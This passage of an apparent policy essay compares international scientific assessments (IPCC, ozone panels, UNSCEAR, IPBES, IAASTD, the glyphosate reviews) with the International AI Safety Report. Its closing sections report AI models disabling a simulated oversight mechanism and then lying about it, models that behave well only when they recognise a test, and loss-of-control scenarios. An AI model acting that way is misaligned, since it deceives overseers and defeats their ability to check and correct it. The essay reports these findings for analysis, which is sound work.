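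In 1990 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The actual rate since then has been about 0.2°C. Part of the difference arose because some greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the panel had assumed, which was a mistake about human behaviour rather than the climate. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC assessments, with the temperatures that followed. Ten projections were consistent with those temperatures, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gas levels.

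The IPCC's projections were less accurate for sea level than for temperature. *Comparing Climate Projections to Observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that average temperature had followed the projections closely, but the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the panel's best estimate of 2.0. *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists tend to understate their findings because their profession values restraint and they fear seeming alarmist. The 2007 report's projected range for sea level left out any future speeding-up of ice flow into the ocean because the panel thought it knew too little to estimate the effect. The report disclosed the omission, but a reader who saw only the range would have come away with too low a figure.

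The AI risk workshop's complaint that the IPCC understates the pace of climate change is therefore right about sea level rise, but the record on average temperature gives it little support. Brysse and colleagues blame scientists' habits as well as politics for this understatement. If they are right, a panel without governments could also understate danger.

### Did it change what governments did?

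The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common account of the science, and Hughes and colleagues describe it as the basis for negotiating the 1992 UN climate convention. Later influence is harder to trace, because requests and findings pass back and forth between the panel and the negotiators. In 2007 IPCC authors published a table, the "Bali Box", that suggested how rich and developing countries might share emission cuts. Negotiators discussed it at that year's climate summit and eventually rejected the approach. Earlier, governments had reached a deal on forests and land use for political and economic reasons, and an IPCC report then supplied the scientific basis and the methods for carrying it out.

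The goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C shows how entangled science and politics can become. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the panel's findings helped put the goal in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Yet Hughes notes that few scientists had studied 1.5°C before then. Governments adopted the goal and invited the IPCC to report on it, and the 2018 report made it a respectable subject for research and negotiation. The United States joined in approving the report's summary but stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a proposal that the UN climate talks "welcome" the report.

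There is good evidence that negotiators use the IPCC's work. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that negotiators do not usually question an approved summary. It is harder to tell how much this has lowered emissions, because nobody can observe a world without the panel, and governments also had national science academies, campaigners and their own weather disasters pushing them to act.

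### Who trusts it?

De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons for the panel's high standing among policymakers. Public trust is harder to judge because pollsters usually ask about climate scientists rather than the IPCC. *Gaps in Public Trust between Scientists and Climate Scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), a study of 68 countries, found that people trusted climate scientists fairly well, though slightly less than scientists in general. The gap was wider among people on the political right.

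In the United States, trust in climate scientists is sharply divided along political lines. *The Politics of Climate* (Pew Research Center, 2016) reported that 39% of adults had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. The figure was 70% among liberal Democrats and 15% among conservative Republicans. Both groups were judging the same scientists, so the scientists' reliability cannot explain the difference.

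In 2009, someone stole and published emails between climate scientists, and critics said the messages showed misconduct. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) found that the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83% in 2008 to 74% around the start of 2010. The loss was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views. Trust fell even though the science was no less reliable than before, and several inquiries later cleared the scientists of fraud.

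By the test of warranted trust, then, the public record is poor. Many people's trust in climate science seems to depend more on politics than on whether it is right. The panel may have made trust higher than it would otherwise have been, but none of these surveys can show that, since they do not compare people who know of the IPCC's work with people who do not. (Experiments on telling people about the climate consensus test a message, not the panel.)

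### The American exit and the stalled seventh assessment

In February 2025 the US government stopped American scientists from taking part in the IPCC, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*. NASA cancelled its contract to support the staff of the panel's working group on limiting climate change, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*. The United States had been the panel's biggest funder, but on 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered it to leave altogether in a memorandum published in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*.

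Some American scientists stayed involved in the IPCC after their government left. Ten US institutions with observer status formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC and nominated 282 experts directly, of whom the panel chose 64. Philanthropies will pay for their travel, according to Folhapress' *Filantropias vão bancar cientistas dos EUA após Trump ordenar saída do painel* (2026). This worked because the IPCC's rules had never required experts to be nominated by governments. It did not help scientists employed by federal agencies, and the working group's staff still lacked secure funding.

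A second dispute, over the schedule, has delayed the work more. The scientists leading the seventh assessment proposed to finish its three volumes by September 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that November. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya were among the countries that wanted longer. They argued that a rushed schedule would shut out scientists from poorer countries, who have fewer resources and do IPCC work unpaid. Supporters of the earlier date suspected oil producers of stalling. Both may be right, since Kenya could object sincerely and Saudi Arabia could still benefit from the objection. The IPCC has made some progress on including scientists from poorer countries. Just over half of the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment come from developing countries or economies in transition, compared with 41% of the team behind the 2021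 volume.

The UN climate panel's member governments normally approve a report timetable in minutes. Their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row since 2024 to end without one, according to *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), and it also ended without a budget. Days later, assessment authors published an open letter, *We will keep working* (Schleussner, 2026). *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that they had warned of a funding crunch and about the reports' timelines. On 4 December the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, Down To Earth, 2026). Their next session is due in Singapore in March 2027.

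The deadlock of nearly three years over a publication date shows that when governments must reach consensus, a minority can keep a report from arriving when it is needed. This is a larger problem than softened wording, which is usually the focus of debate about line-by-line approval. The deadlock is also fairly strong evidence that the reports matter, because governments would hardly argue for that long over something they expected to ignore.

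### What may not carry over to AI

Climate scientists work largely from public data. Several groups separately calculate the world's average temperature from weather station and ship records, so comparing their results would reveal a mistake by one of them. The IPCC's rules also require that reviewers can see, on request, any unpublished material a draft cites. An AI panel with the same rule could not cite a company's confidential test results unless the company let the reviewers see them. Without the rule, readers would have to trust evidence that the panel's own reviewers had not checked.

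The calibrated language depends on a mature discipline. The IPCC could call a range "likely" in the 2021 volume because several research groups had studied the same question with models they could compare with more than a century of measurements. Few questions about the risks of advanced AI have been studied nearly as thoroughly. An AI panel that used the IPCC's terms honestly would often have to report limited evidence and low confidence, and could seldom justify giving a probability.

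Speed is another problem for an AI panel modelled on the IPCC. The IPCC chose authors for its 2021 volume three and a half years before it appeared, and the physics of the climate did not change in the meantime. If an AI panel on that schedule had picked its authors in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it would have published in the summer of 2026, and its chapters on what AI systems can do would have needed rewriting several times. Rapid change does help a panel earn trust in one way, because people can check its forecasts sooner. It took decades to see how well the 1990 temperature projection held up, but anyone can check a forecast of next year's AI capabilities next year, provided the panel makes it specific enough to be proved wrong.

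## What do scientific assessments of ozone, radiation, biodiversity, farming and chemicals show?

The IPCC is a single case, so its record cannot show which of its features persuaded governments. Comparing five other cases is more useful because their outcomes differed so much. Governments have almost eliminated the chemicals that the ozone panels study, while three leading agricultural countries withheld their approval from an assessment of farming. In 2015, two public agencies announced opposite conclusions, within eight months of each other, about whether the same weedkiller causes cancer.

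### Ozone: advice from the industries that had to change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Article 6 requires governments to review these controls at least every four years. Before each review, the governments convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they examine. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another environmental effects, and another technology and economics.

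The technology panel is the most relevant to AI because it depends on industry. Most of its 18 to 22 members chair committees that originally covered the industries using CFCs, such as refrigeration. Members keep their regular jobs, some in companies, so employers bear much of the cost. They write their reports by consensus and record minority views, and governments do not edit the text. Under terms of reference published by UNEP, the panel presents technical and economic information but may not recommend policy or judge national plans.

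An engineer who builds refrigerators knows better than an atmospheric chemist whether a new coolant will work, but the engineer's employer may want to delay adopting it. Members therefore declare their interests every year, and UNEP (2025) publishes the declarations. One co-chair disclosed frequent work for the agencies that carry out the treaty, and dealings with users of methyl bromide, a fumigant the treaty controls. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, and companies' conflicting interests probably helped more, since firms that relied on CFCs wanted time and firms with a substitute to sell wanted a deadline.

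The treaty itself has worked. The 2022 scientific assessment confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world (Braun, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*, 2023). The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade because of unusual weather. But Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

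It is harder to know how much credit the panels deserve. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, and *Assessment Panels*, a history from the treaty's secretariat, dates the start of the panels to 1988, so they cannot have brought about the original agreement, although earlier scientific reviews may have. The 1987 text only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990, after the panels' first reports, governments agreed to end that use. This timing is consistent with the panels having influenced the decision. But chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made a ban cheaper for governments and gave some large producers a reason to support it.

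The panels also answer specific questions that governments ask when making decisions, so the experts know who will use their answers and when. In 2022, for example, governments commissioned a study of how much money a fund for poorer countries would need in 2024–2026, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations.

Regular review did not catch every problem in time. The treaty exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because people estimated that only 0.5% of production leaked and expected production to fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that an April 2026 study found this use had grown by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6% was escaping. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

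### Radiation and biodiversity: influence that is hard to measure

The UN set up its committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public. Its first members included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, all of which were testing nuclear weapons. Today 31 countries appoint its experts, who agree their findings by consensus, and the UN funds the work from its regular budget. The committee does not set standards or assess the benefits of nuclear technology or the economics of controlling it.

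Regulators use UNSCEAR's estimates when they set limits on exposure, so its influence can at least be traced. The evidence for its high reputation comes mostly from people close to it. In a 1998 United Nations document, the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed the committee's authority to its independence and the quality of its reports. Japan's Ministry of the Environment describes the committee as politically neutral, but the ministry has had to reassure the public about radiation since the Fukushima accident of 2011. These statements show that official bodies rely on UNSCEAR, but not that the public trusts it or that it would have less authority if it also set standards. Its subject may explain part of its success, because scientists can measure a dose of radiation and have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades.

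Governments founded the biodiversity platform IPBES in 2012 to assess the state of nature and what people get from it. Its member governments elect a panel of 25 experts to oversee the science, and larger teams write each assessment. Governments approve the summaries line by line, as they do at the IPCC. A trust fund finances the platform, and Velasco and colleagues warn that the constant need to raise money may influence its priorities.

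IPBES draws on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities as well as published science. A community that has fished one river for generations may know things about it that have never been published. But reconciling kinds of evidence that follow different standards makes the assessments more complex. Velasco and colleagues credit IPBES with broadening how policymakers value nature, to include its cultural importance as well as its material uses. In 2019 IPBES reported that about a million species were threatened with extinction, and in 2022 governments adopted new global targets for protecting nature. The report may well have helped, but the order of events is weak evidence of this, because governments had been negotiating such targets since before IPBES existed.

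### Farming: a large assessment that changed little

The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began planning the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) in 2002. The Bank was initially interested in genetically modified (GM) crops, but the mandate grew to cover the effects of agricultural knowledge and technology on hunger, poverty, health and the environment over the previous 50 years and up to 2050.

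Interest groups nominated authors for the agricultural assessment, some people nominated themselves, and a governing bureau chose about 400. The bureau had seats for 30 governments, 8 international organisations and 22 others, including six each for companies, farm producers and campaign groups. Funders included the World Bank, the Global Environment Facility, individual governments and CropLife International, the agrochemical trade association. The assessment cost about $12 million, or roughly $25 million counting participants' unpaid time and travel, according to the World Bank's *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010).

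In early 2008, shortly before the final draft, CropLife and the seed and pesticide company Syngenta withdrew. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report* attributes this mainly to the report's critical view of genetic engineering and industrial farming. In April, 57 governments approved the reports in Johannesburg. A lead author, writing for the American farm-policy institute IATP, recalled that many changes had been made to win over the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain, without success. Britain approved the reports a few months later (Ishii-Eiteman and Li Ching, 2008, *The IAASTD Report*). The other three never fully approved the global summary but called the work a "valuable and important contribution", so Velasco and colleagues' statement that they rejected the assessment is slightly too strong.

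Two years later the World Bank's evaluators rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory". They found modest impact at best on international policy and negligible impact within countries. The assessment had ended without agreement on GM crops or organic farming, the two disputes the Bank most wanted settled. It had also dropped its planned computer scenarios of the future. A deal with the publisher then kept the reports off the web for six months, when people might have wanted to read them.

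Much of the trouble came from how the organisers chose the authors. One person described the selection to the evaluators as "a battle for control of the pen". In a survey of participants, 46% of those from agricultural research centres and technical bodies rated the selection below average, compared with 8% of those from campaign groups. A group that believes the other side of a dispute picked the authors has little reason to accept what they write.

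However, the Bank's evaluators were not neutral about the content. They thought the reports undervalued new technology, and the Bank, which had sponsored the assessment, worried about its own reputation. An earlier evaluation commissioned by the Bank's agriculture department had rated the outcome satisfactory. Two years is also a short time for national policy to change. Still, *Food Fight*, an academic article on the assessment, supports the harsher verdict. It concludes that "almost everything that could go wrong did" and treats the assessment as a cautionary tale.

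The farming assessment's difficulties seem to have had more to do with its subject and design than with its leadership. Its director, Robert Watson, had chaired the IPCC and helped lead the successful ozone science panel, and he later chaired IPBES.

### Two verdicts on one weedkiller

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

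The usual explanation is that the two bodies answered different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some level of exposure. Risk is how likely that harm is at people's actual level of exposure. Sunlight is a cancer hazard, but an hour of it a week poses little risk to most people. Similarly, a test may show that an AI model can help someone attack a computer network, but the risk also depends on who has access to the model and how well the network is defended.

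Stabroek News' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) attributed the disagreement over glyphosate to the agencies' different roles, with IARC identifying hazards and EFSA assessing risks. It describes those roles correctly, but they do not explain the disagreement. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) shows that EFSA judged the hazard before the risk and disagreed with IARC at that first step. Tarazona and colleagues worked for EFSA and the German institute that drafted the European assessment, so they were defending their own conclusion, but they set out in detail which evidence each body counted.

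| | IARC | European assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | A working group of 17 scientists | German officials drafted; EFSA and national experts reviewed |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Studies of people | Published studies, mostly of farmers | The same studies |
| Long-term animal studies | 2 in mice and 5 in rats, mostly known from regulators' summaries | The same 7, plus 5 newer industry studies, with access to the full industry reports |
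| Damage to DNA in living mammals | Damage in 5 of 11 studies | 16 main studies, mostly negative |
| Hazard | Probably causes cancer | Unlikely to cause cancer |
| Risk | Not assessed | No concern found for consumers |

IARC and the European reviewers also weighed the same results differently. In one study, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 male mice that got no glyphosate, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 at rising doses. IARC counted this as evidence because a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups, was statistically significant. The European reviewers discounted it because no single group differed significantly from the untreated mice, and because the highest dose was nearly five times the recommended maximum for such tests, enough to make the animals ill in ways that might cause tumours indirectly. IARC's defenders replied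 that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours. Competent scientists could interpret a difference of two mice either way.

The doses show why the distinction between hazard and risk matters. Mice on that highest dose received 4,841 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Tarazona and colleagues used residues in European food to estimate people's long-term intake at about 0.6% of the acceptable daily limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.003 milligrams per kilogram. The mice received about 1.6 million times as much. Even if IARC was right about the hazard, we can learn little from these tumours about the danger of eating bread. The studies of people mostly concern farm workers, whose exposure is higher. In 2016 a joint meeting of experts from the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. IARC's finding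 is compatible with that one, but not with EFSA's verdict on hazard.

IARC's rules limit it to public material, which lets outsiders check its reasoning, but this also meant it missed five relevant studies. EFSA's rules let it use more evidence, but much of that evidence came from companies that wanted the product approved, and outsiders could not see all of it. An EFSA spokesman said in Alberta Farmer Express' *Scientists take sides* that a study's sponsor is irrelevant if the study "is designed, carried out and reported well". That is true of any one study, but sponsors may also influence which studies are done.

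The worry about industry evidence became more serious in December 2025, when a journal retracted an influential paper from 2000 that had found glyphosate posed no risk to human health. The paper relied heavily on unpublished studies by Monsanto, which made Roundup, and emails that emerged in lawsuits showed the company's scientists helping to draft it, according to Newsmax's *Weedkiller Study Retraction Reignites Debate Over Roundup Safety* (2026). The published record, which IARC's rule treats as the safer source, can therefore also hide a company's influence. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer or that EFSA's separate review was wrong.

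Whether glyphosate causes cancer remains unsettled. A large 2017 study of American agricultural workers found no link. The toxicologist David Eastmond, who served on the 2016 joint meeting, calls the picture "messy" in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026). A 2025 study of 1,020 rats reported more tumours at doses at or above the European daily limit. The EU's chemicals agency reviewed the rat study in September 2026 and kept its view that glyphosate should not be classed as a carcinogen. The agency judged only the hazard, and EFSA then had six months to say what the study means for risk (G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*). In November, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health published reviews that linked glyphosate to blood cancers in people, with caveats about inconsistent studies. The reviews also found evidence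 that it causes tumours in rodents (Interia's *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu. Znaleźli związek z rakiem krwi*).

IARC cannot ban anything, but its verdict led the European reviewers to re-examine the cancer evidence while their own assessment was under way. This is unusually direct evidence that one assessment influenced another. The verdict did not change the outcome in Europe, where glyphosate is approved until December 2033, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. In the United States, thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto. Bayer, which bought the company in 2018, has paid more than $10 billion to settle about 100,000 claims without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody knows how many of those claims would have succeeded without IARC's classification.

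The two systems disagree less often than the glyphosate dispute suggests. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed and found equivalent classifications for 29. Where the classifications differed, the EU's was more often the stricter one.

### Does separating assessment from regulation make it credible?

Velasco and colleagues want to keep assessment separate from rule-making to shield experts from political pressure. They claim that this separation "consistently enhances credibility" but cite no study for it. Lead author Lucia Velasco heads AI policy at the UN Office of Digital and Emerging Technologies, which hosts the secretariat of the UN's new AI panel. That panel separates assessment from regulation, as the paper recommends. The claim may still be true, but Velasco's stake in it is a reason to ask for evidence.

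Separating assessment from rule-making cannot explain why some bodies in these five cases succeeded and others did not, because all of them had that separation. The ozone panels, UNSCEAR, IPBES and IAASTD assessed evidence and left the rules to others. So did both sides of the glyphosate dispute, since IARC has no regulatory power and the European Commission, not EFSA, proposes whether to approve a pesticide. Despite the separation, IAASTD failed to persuade three major governments and EFSA faced accusations of serving industry.

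A fair test would compare these bodies with others that both assess and regulate, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does for pesticides. The EPA reached much the same conclusion on glyphosate as EFSA, and in 2022 a court threw out the human health part of its assessment. That ruling is only weak evidence against combining the two roles, because the separate European agencies have also faced fierce criticism. The mechanism Velasco and colleagues describe is plausible, and separation may well help, but these cases don't support the word "consistently".

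Too much distance from governments may even do harm. The ozone panels, the most successful of the group, work closely with governments, though they do not recommend policy. Governments choose the panels' members, write their questions and wait for the answers, but the panels have kept control of the findings.

### Conditions that recur

The assessments that led to action went to groups that were already expecting them. The ozone panels report to regular meetings of treaty members, who must review their controls, and UNSCEAR's estimates go to bodies that set safety standards. IAASTD, by contrast, closed as soon as it had issued its reports. It had no budget for explaining them, and nobody was obliged to respond.

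A narrow question also helped. Experts could usually find out whether a substitute for CFCs worked in a given industry, but no evidence could settle what all of agriculture should look like in 2050. The question about glyphosate was very narrow, but the two agencies could still follow their own rules properly and reach different answers, because they had not agreed beforehand which studies to admit or how to treat tumours at extreme doses. Rival AI panels could likewise disagree if they have not settled whether to use confidential company tests.

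Giving industry a role had mixed results. Company experts supplied practical knowledge to the ozone panels. The agrochemical industry had seats on IAASTD's bureau and helped fund the assessment, but left when the draft went against its interests. The results probably differed because of what each industry stood to lose. Many firms could make or use substitutes for CFCs, whereas IAASTD's conclusions challenged the products its industry members sold. Cheap substitutes, which no panel can create by being independent or well organised, also made it easier for governments to act on the ozone findings.

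Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially when they include both a famous success and a notorious failure. Ozone had nearly every advantage at once: a narrow question, willing governments, affordable substitutes and a regular schedule. Governments that already intend to act are also more likely to give a panel a clear task and steady support, so these conditions may be a result of political will rather than a cause of action.

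## What have the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus achieved?

Pouget and colleagues wanted an independent yearly report on advanced AI alongside a negotiated UN report. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is already close to the independent report they wanted. Scientists write it, and governments advise on the text without approving it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. The Singapore Consensus, which grew partly out of the Safety Report, is an agreed list of what safety researchers should work on. Both have brought together experts from rival countries. It is harder to judge how much the agreement between the two documents counts as evidence, because many of the same people produced both.

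### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety and agreed to support a scientific report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, became its chair. Six months later, Bengio published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris.

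That edition was partly out of date when it appeared. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024 but before publication, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning, including one that Bengio had thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear this in mind. Later in 2025, the team began publishing shorter key updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The first, in October, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the team did this because the field moved too fast for one report a year.

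Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. They narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN Panel. The benefits of AI have always been outside the report's scope.

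| Edition | Experts | Who nominated advisers | US government nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Yes |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Yes |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | No |

### Who controls the text

A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to reviewers from companies and civil society, to senior advisers such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments nominate. Some panel members are civil servants and others are academics, and Japan nominated someone from Sony. The panel helped shape the scope of the interim version, but in 2026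 it gave only technical feedback. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so a government cannot block a sentence, as it can at the IPCC. However, governments have not committed themselves to the findings.

Bengio has final responsibility for the report, which is a lot of authority for one person on a disputed subject. He told Transformer that several concerns about AI had been only theoretical until the past year, and that "we can't be in total denial" now. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own, an approach the 2026 edition describes as one possible safeguard. The edition presents the views of sceptics of extreme risk fairly, and there is no sign that Bengio's opinions distorted it. Still, outsiders who can judge independence only by visible ties would have more reason for confidence if someone else had final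 responsibility for the pages on these subjects.

The British government commissioned the report and owns the copyright. The secretariat is housed in the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and a second team works at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio is based. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the British role as operational support, and Bengio writes that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. But the report also cites research by the institute that houses its secretariat, for example on whether models could copy themselves to new computers.

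The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend specific policies, but it describes the choices that policymakers face and identifies which safeguards have been shown to work and which have not. Like the IPCC's similar rule, this restriction lets a government accept a finding without accepting any proposed remedy.

Two other practices affect how far a reader can check the work. The interim edition put an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company had published or that company staff had mostly written, so readers can see which evidence comes from the firms under discussion. The 2026 edition still does this. The interim edition also had a section headed "Differing views", and Ireland's complaint about the edition's negative tone was a dissent of this kind. Neither full edition lists such a section in its contents, and both state only that contributors differ on some points.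 Dropping the section was a mistake, because a page of named dissents takes little effort to include and shows that the agreement elsewhere is real.

### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may have already happened or become unavoidable.

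A made-up example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a safety measure costs 10 units and would prevent a harm costing 100, and that there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 10. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real and pay for the measure only if it is, unless the harm has already happened. Let s be the chance that a real danger does its harm before the evidence arrives. The expected cost of waiting is

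0.2 × [100s + 10(1 − s)] = 2 + 18s

so waiting is cheaper as long as s is below about 44%. Now suppose that the measure works only half the time. Acting now costs 10 for the measure plus an expected 10 for the harm it fails to prevent, or 20 in all. Waiting costs 12 + 8s, which is never more than 20, so the government loses nothing by waiting.

Two people can therefore agree on the size of a danger and disagree about acting on it, because one of them expects the harm to come before any warning or has more faith in the proposed measure. Scientists can study whether a warning would come first and whether the measure would work. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, increases the risk of harm without warning, because a model may behave well only during tests.

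The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance which evidence of danger would trigger which safeguards, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the first approach allows its release and the second blocks it. The report doesn't choose between them because that would be a policy recommendation.

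### A well-supported finding: attackers use AI

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report said that AI systems could do low- and medium-complexity hacking tasks, and that state-sponsored attackers were exploring the use of AI. A year later, the next edition found "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were actively using it.

They distinguish this finding from the stronger claims that AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall and that it helps attackers more than defenders. They call the first claim uncertain, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection, and they leave the second open. They also judge that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up access, but probably played only a secondary part in the growing theft of data and passwords.

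The asterisks show that much of this evidence comes from companies. They mark all four sources cited for AI use by state-linked groups, as well as the source for the most striking case, in which an attacker automated 80–90% of the work of a break-in. This reliance on companies is hard to avoid because outsiders mostly cannot see how people misuse the companies' products. A company's admission of misuse is more believable because it is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the model is.

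The International AI Safety Report cites competition results, which outsiders can check. It says that one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software for the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The summary at the start of that section doesn't mention that the flaws were planted, and it adds that the result put the system in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The summary seems to confuse two contests, since the DARPA finalists all used AI systems. The error doesn't undermine the main finding, but it makes the evidence sound stronger to someone who reads only the summary. Elsewhere the report is careful about the limits of such contests, noting that one AI system placed in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

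### A contested finding: loss of control

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this. Opinion about the next several years ranged from those who considered it implausible to those who considered it likely.

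The 2026 edition breaks the argument into parts, though it does not settle it. Loss of control would require systems that can undermine human control, that tend to use this ability in harmful ways, and that people have put in a position to do so. In one laboratory experiment it cites, some models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But it also reports that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers and copy themselves. They also lost track of long tasks, although the length of task they could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

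This is a useful way to report a disagreement. A sceptic can say which of the conditions will never hold, and a later experiment may show whether that is right. The report is much less informative about how many experts hold each view. "Some" find even human extinction plausible and "others" think such outcomes implausible, which could describe an even split or a few dissenters on either side. The report gives no probability either. That restraint is defensible given how thin the evidence is, but it means a government can't tell how opinion is distributed.

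The International AI Safety Report's description of current systems was also soon out of date. In February 2026 it found mostly rudimentary signs of AI resisting oversight, in laboratory settings. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) called such resistance a major practical problem for safety testing.

### What surveys add

Surveys can show how many researchers hold each view, which the Safety Report does not. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely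 than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority than it was getting.

Both sides of the division over extreme risk therefore have substantial support within the field. But Grace and colleagues collected the answers in 2023, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and the difference of 13 percentage points between wordings of the question suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

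According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*, a more recent MIT survey asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk. For 18 of the categories, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 above 10%. A catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm on the scale of a civilisation. A severe cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so experts who agree that a catastrophe is fairly likely may be thinking of different events.

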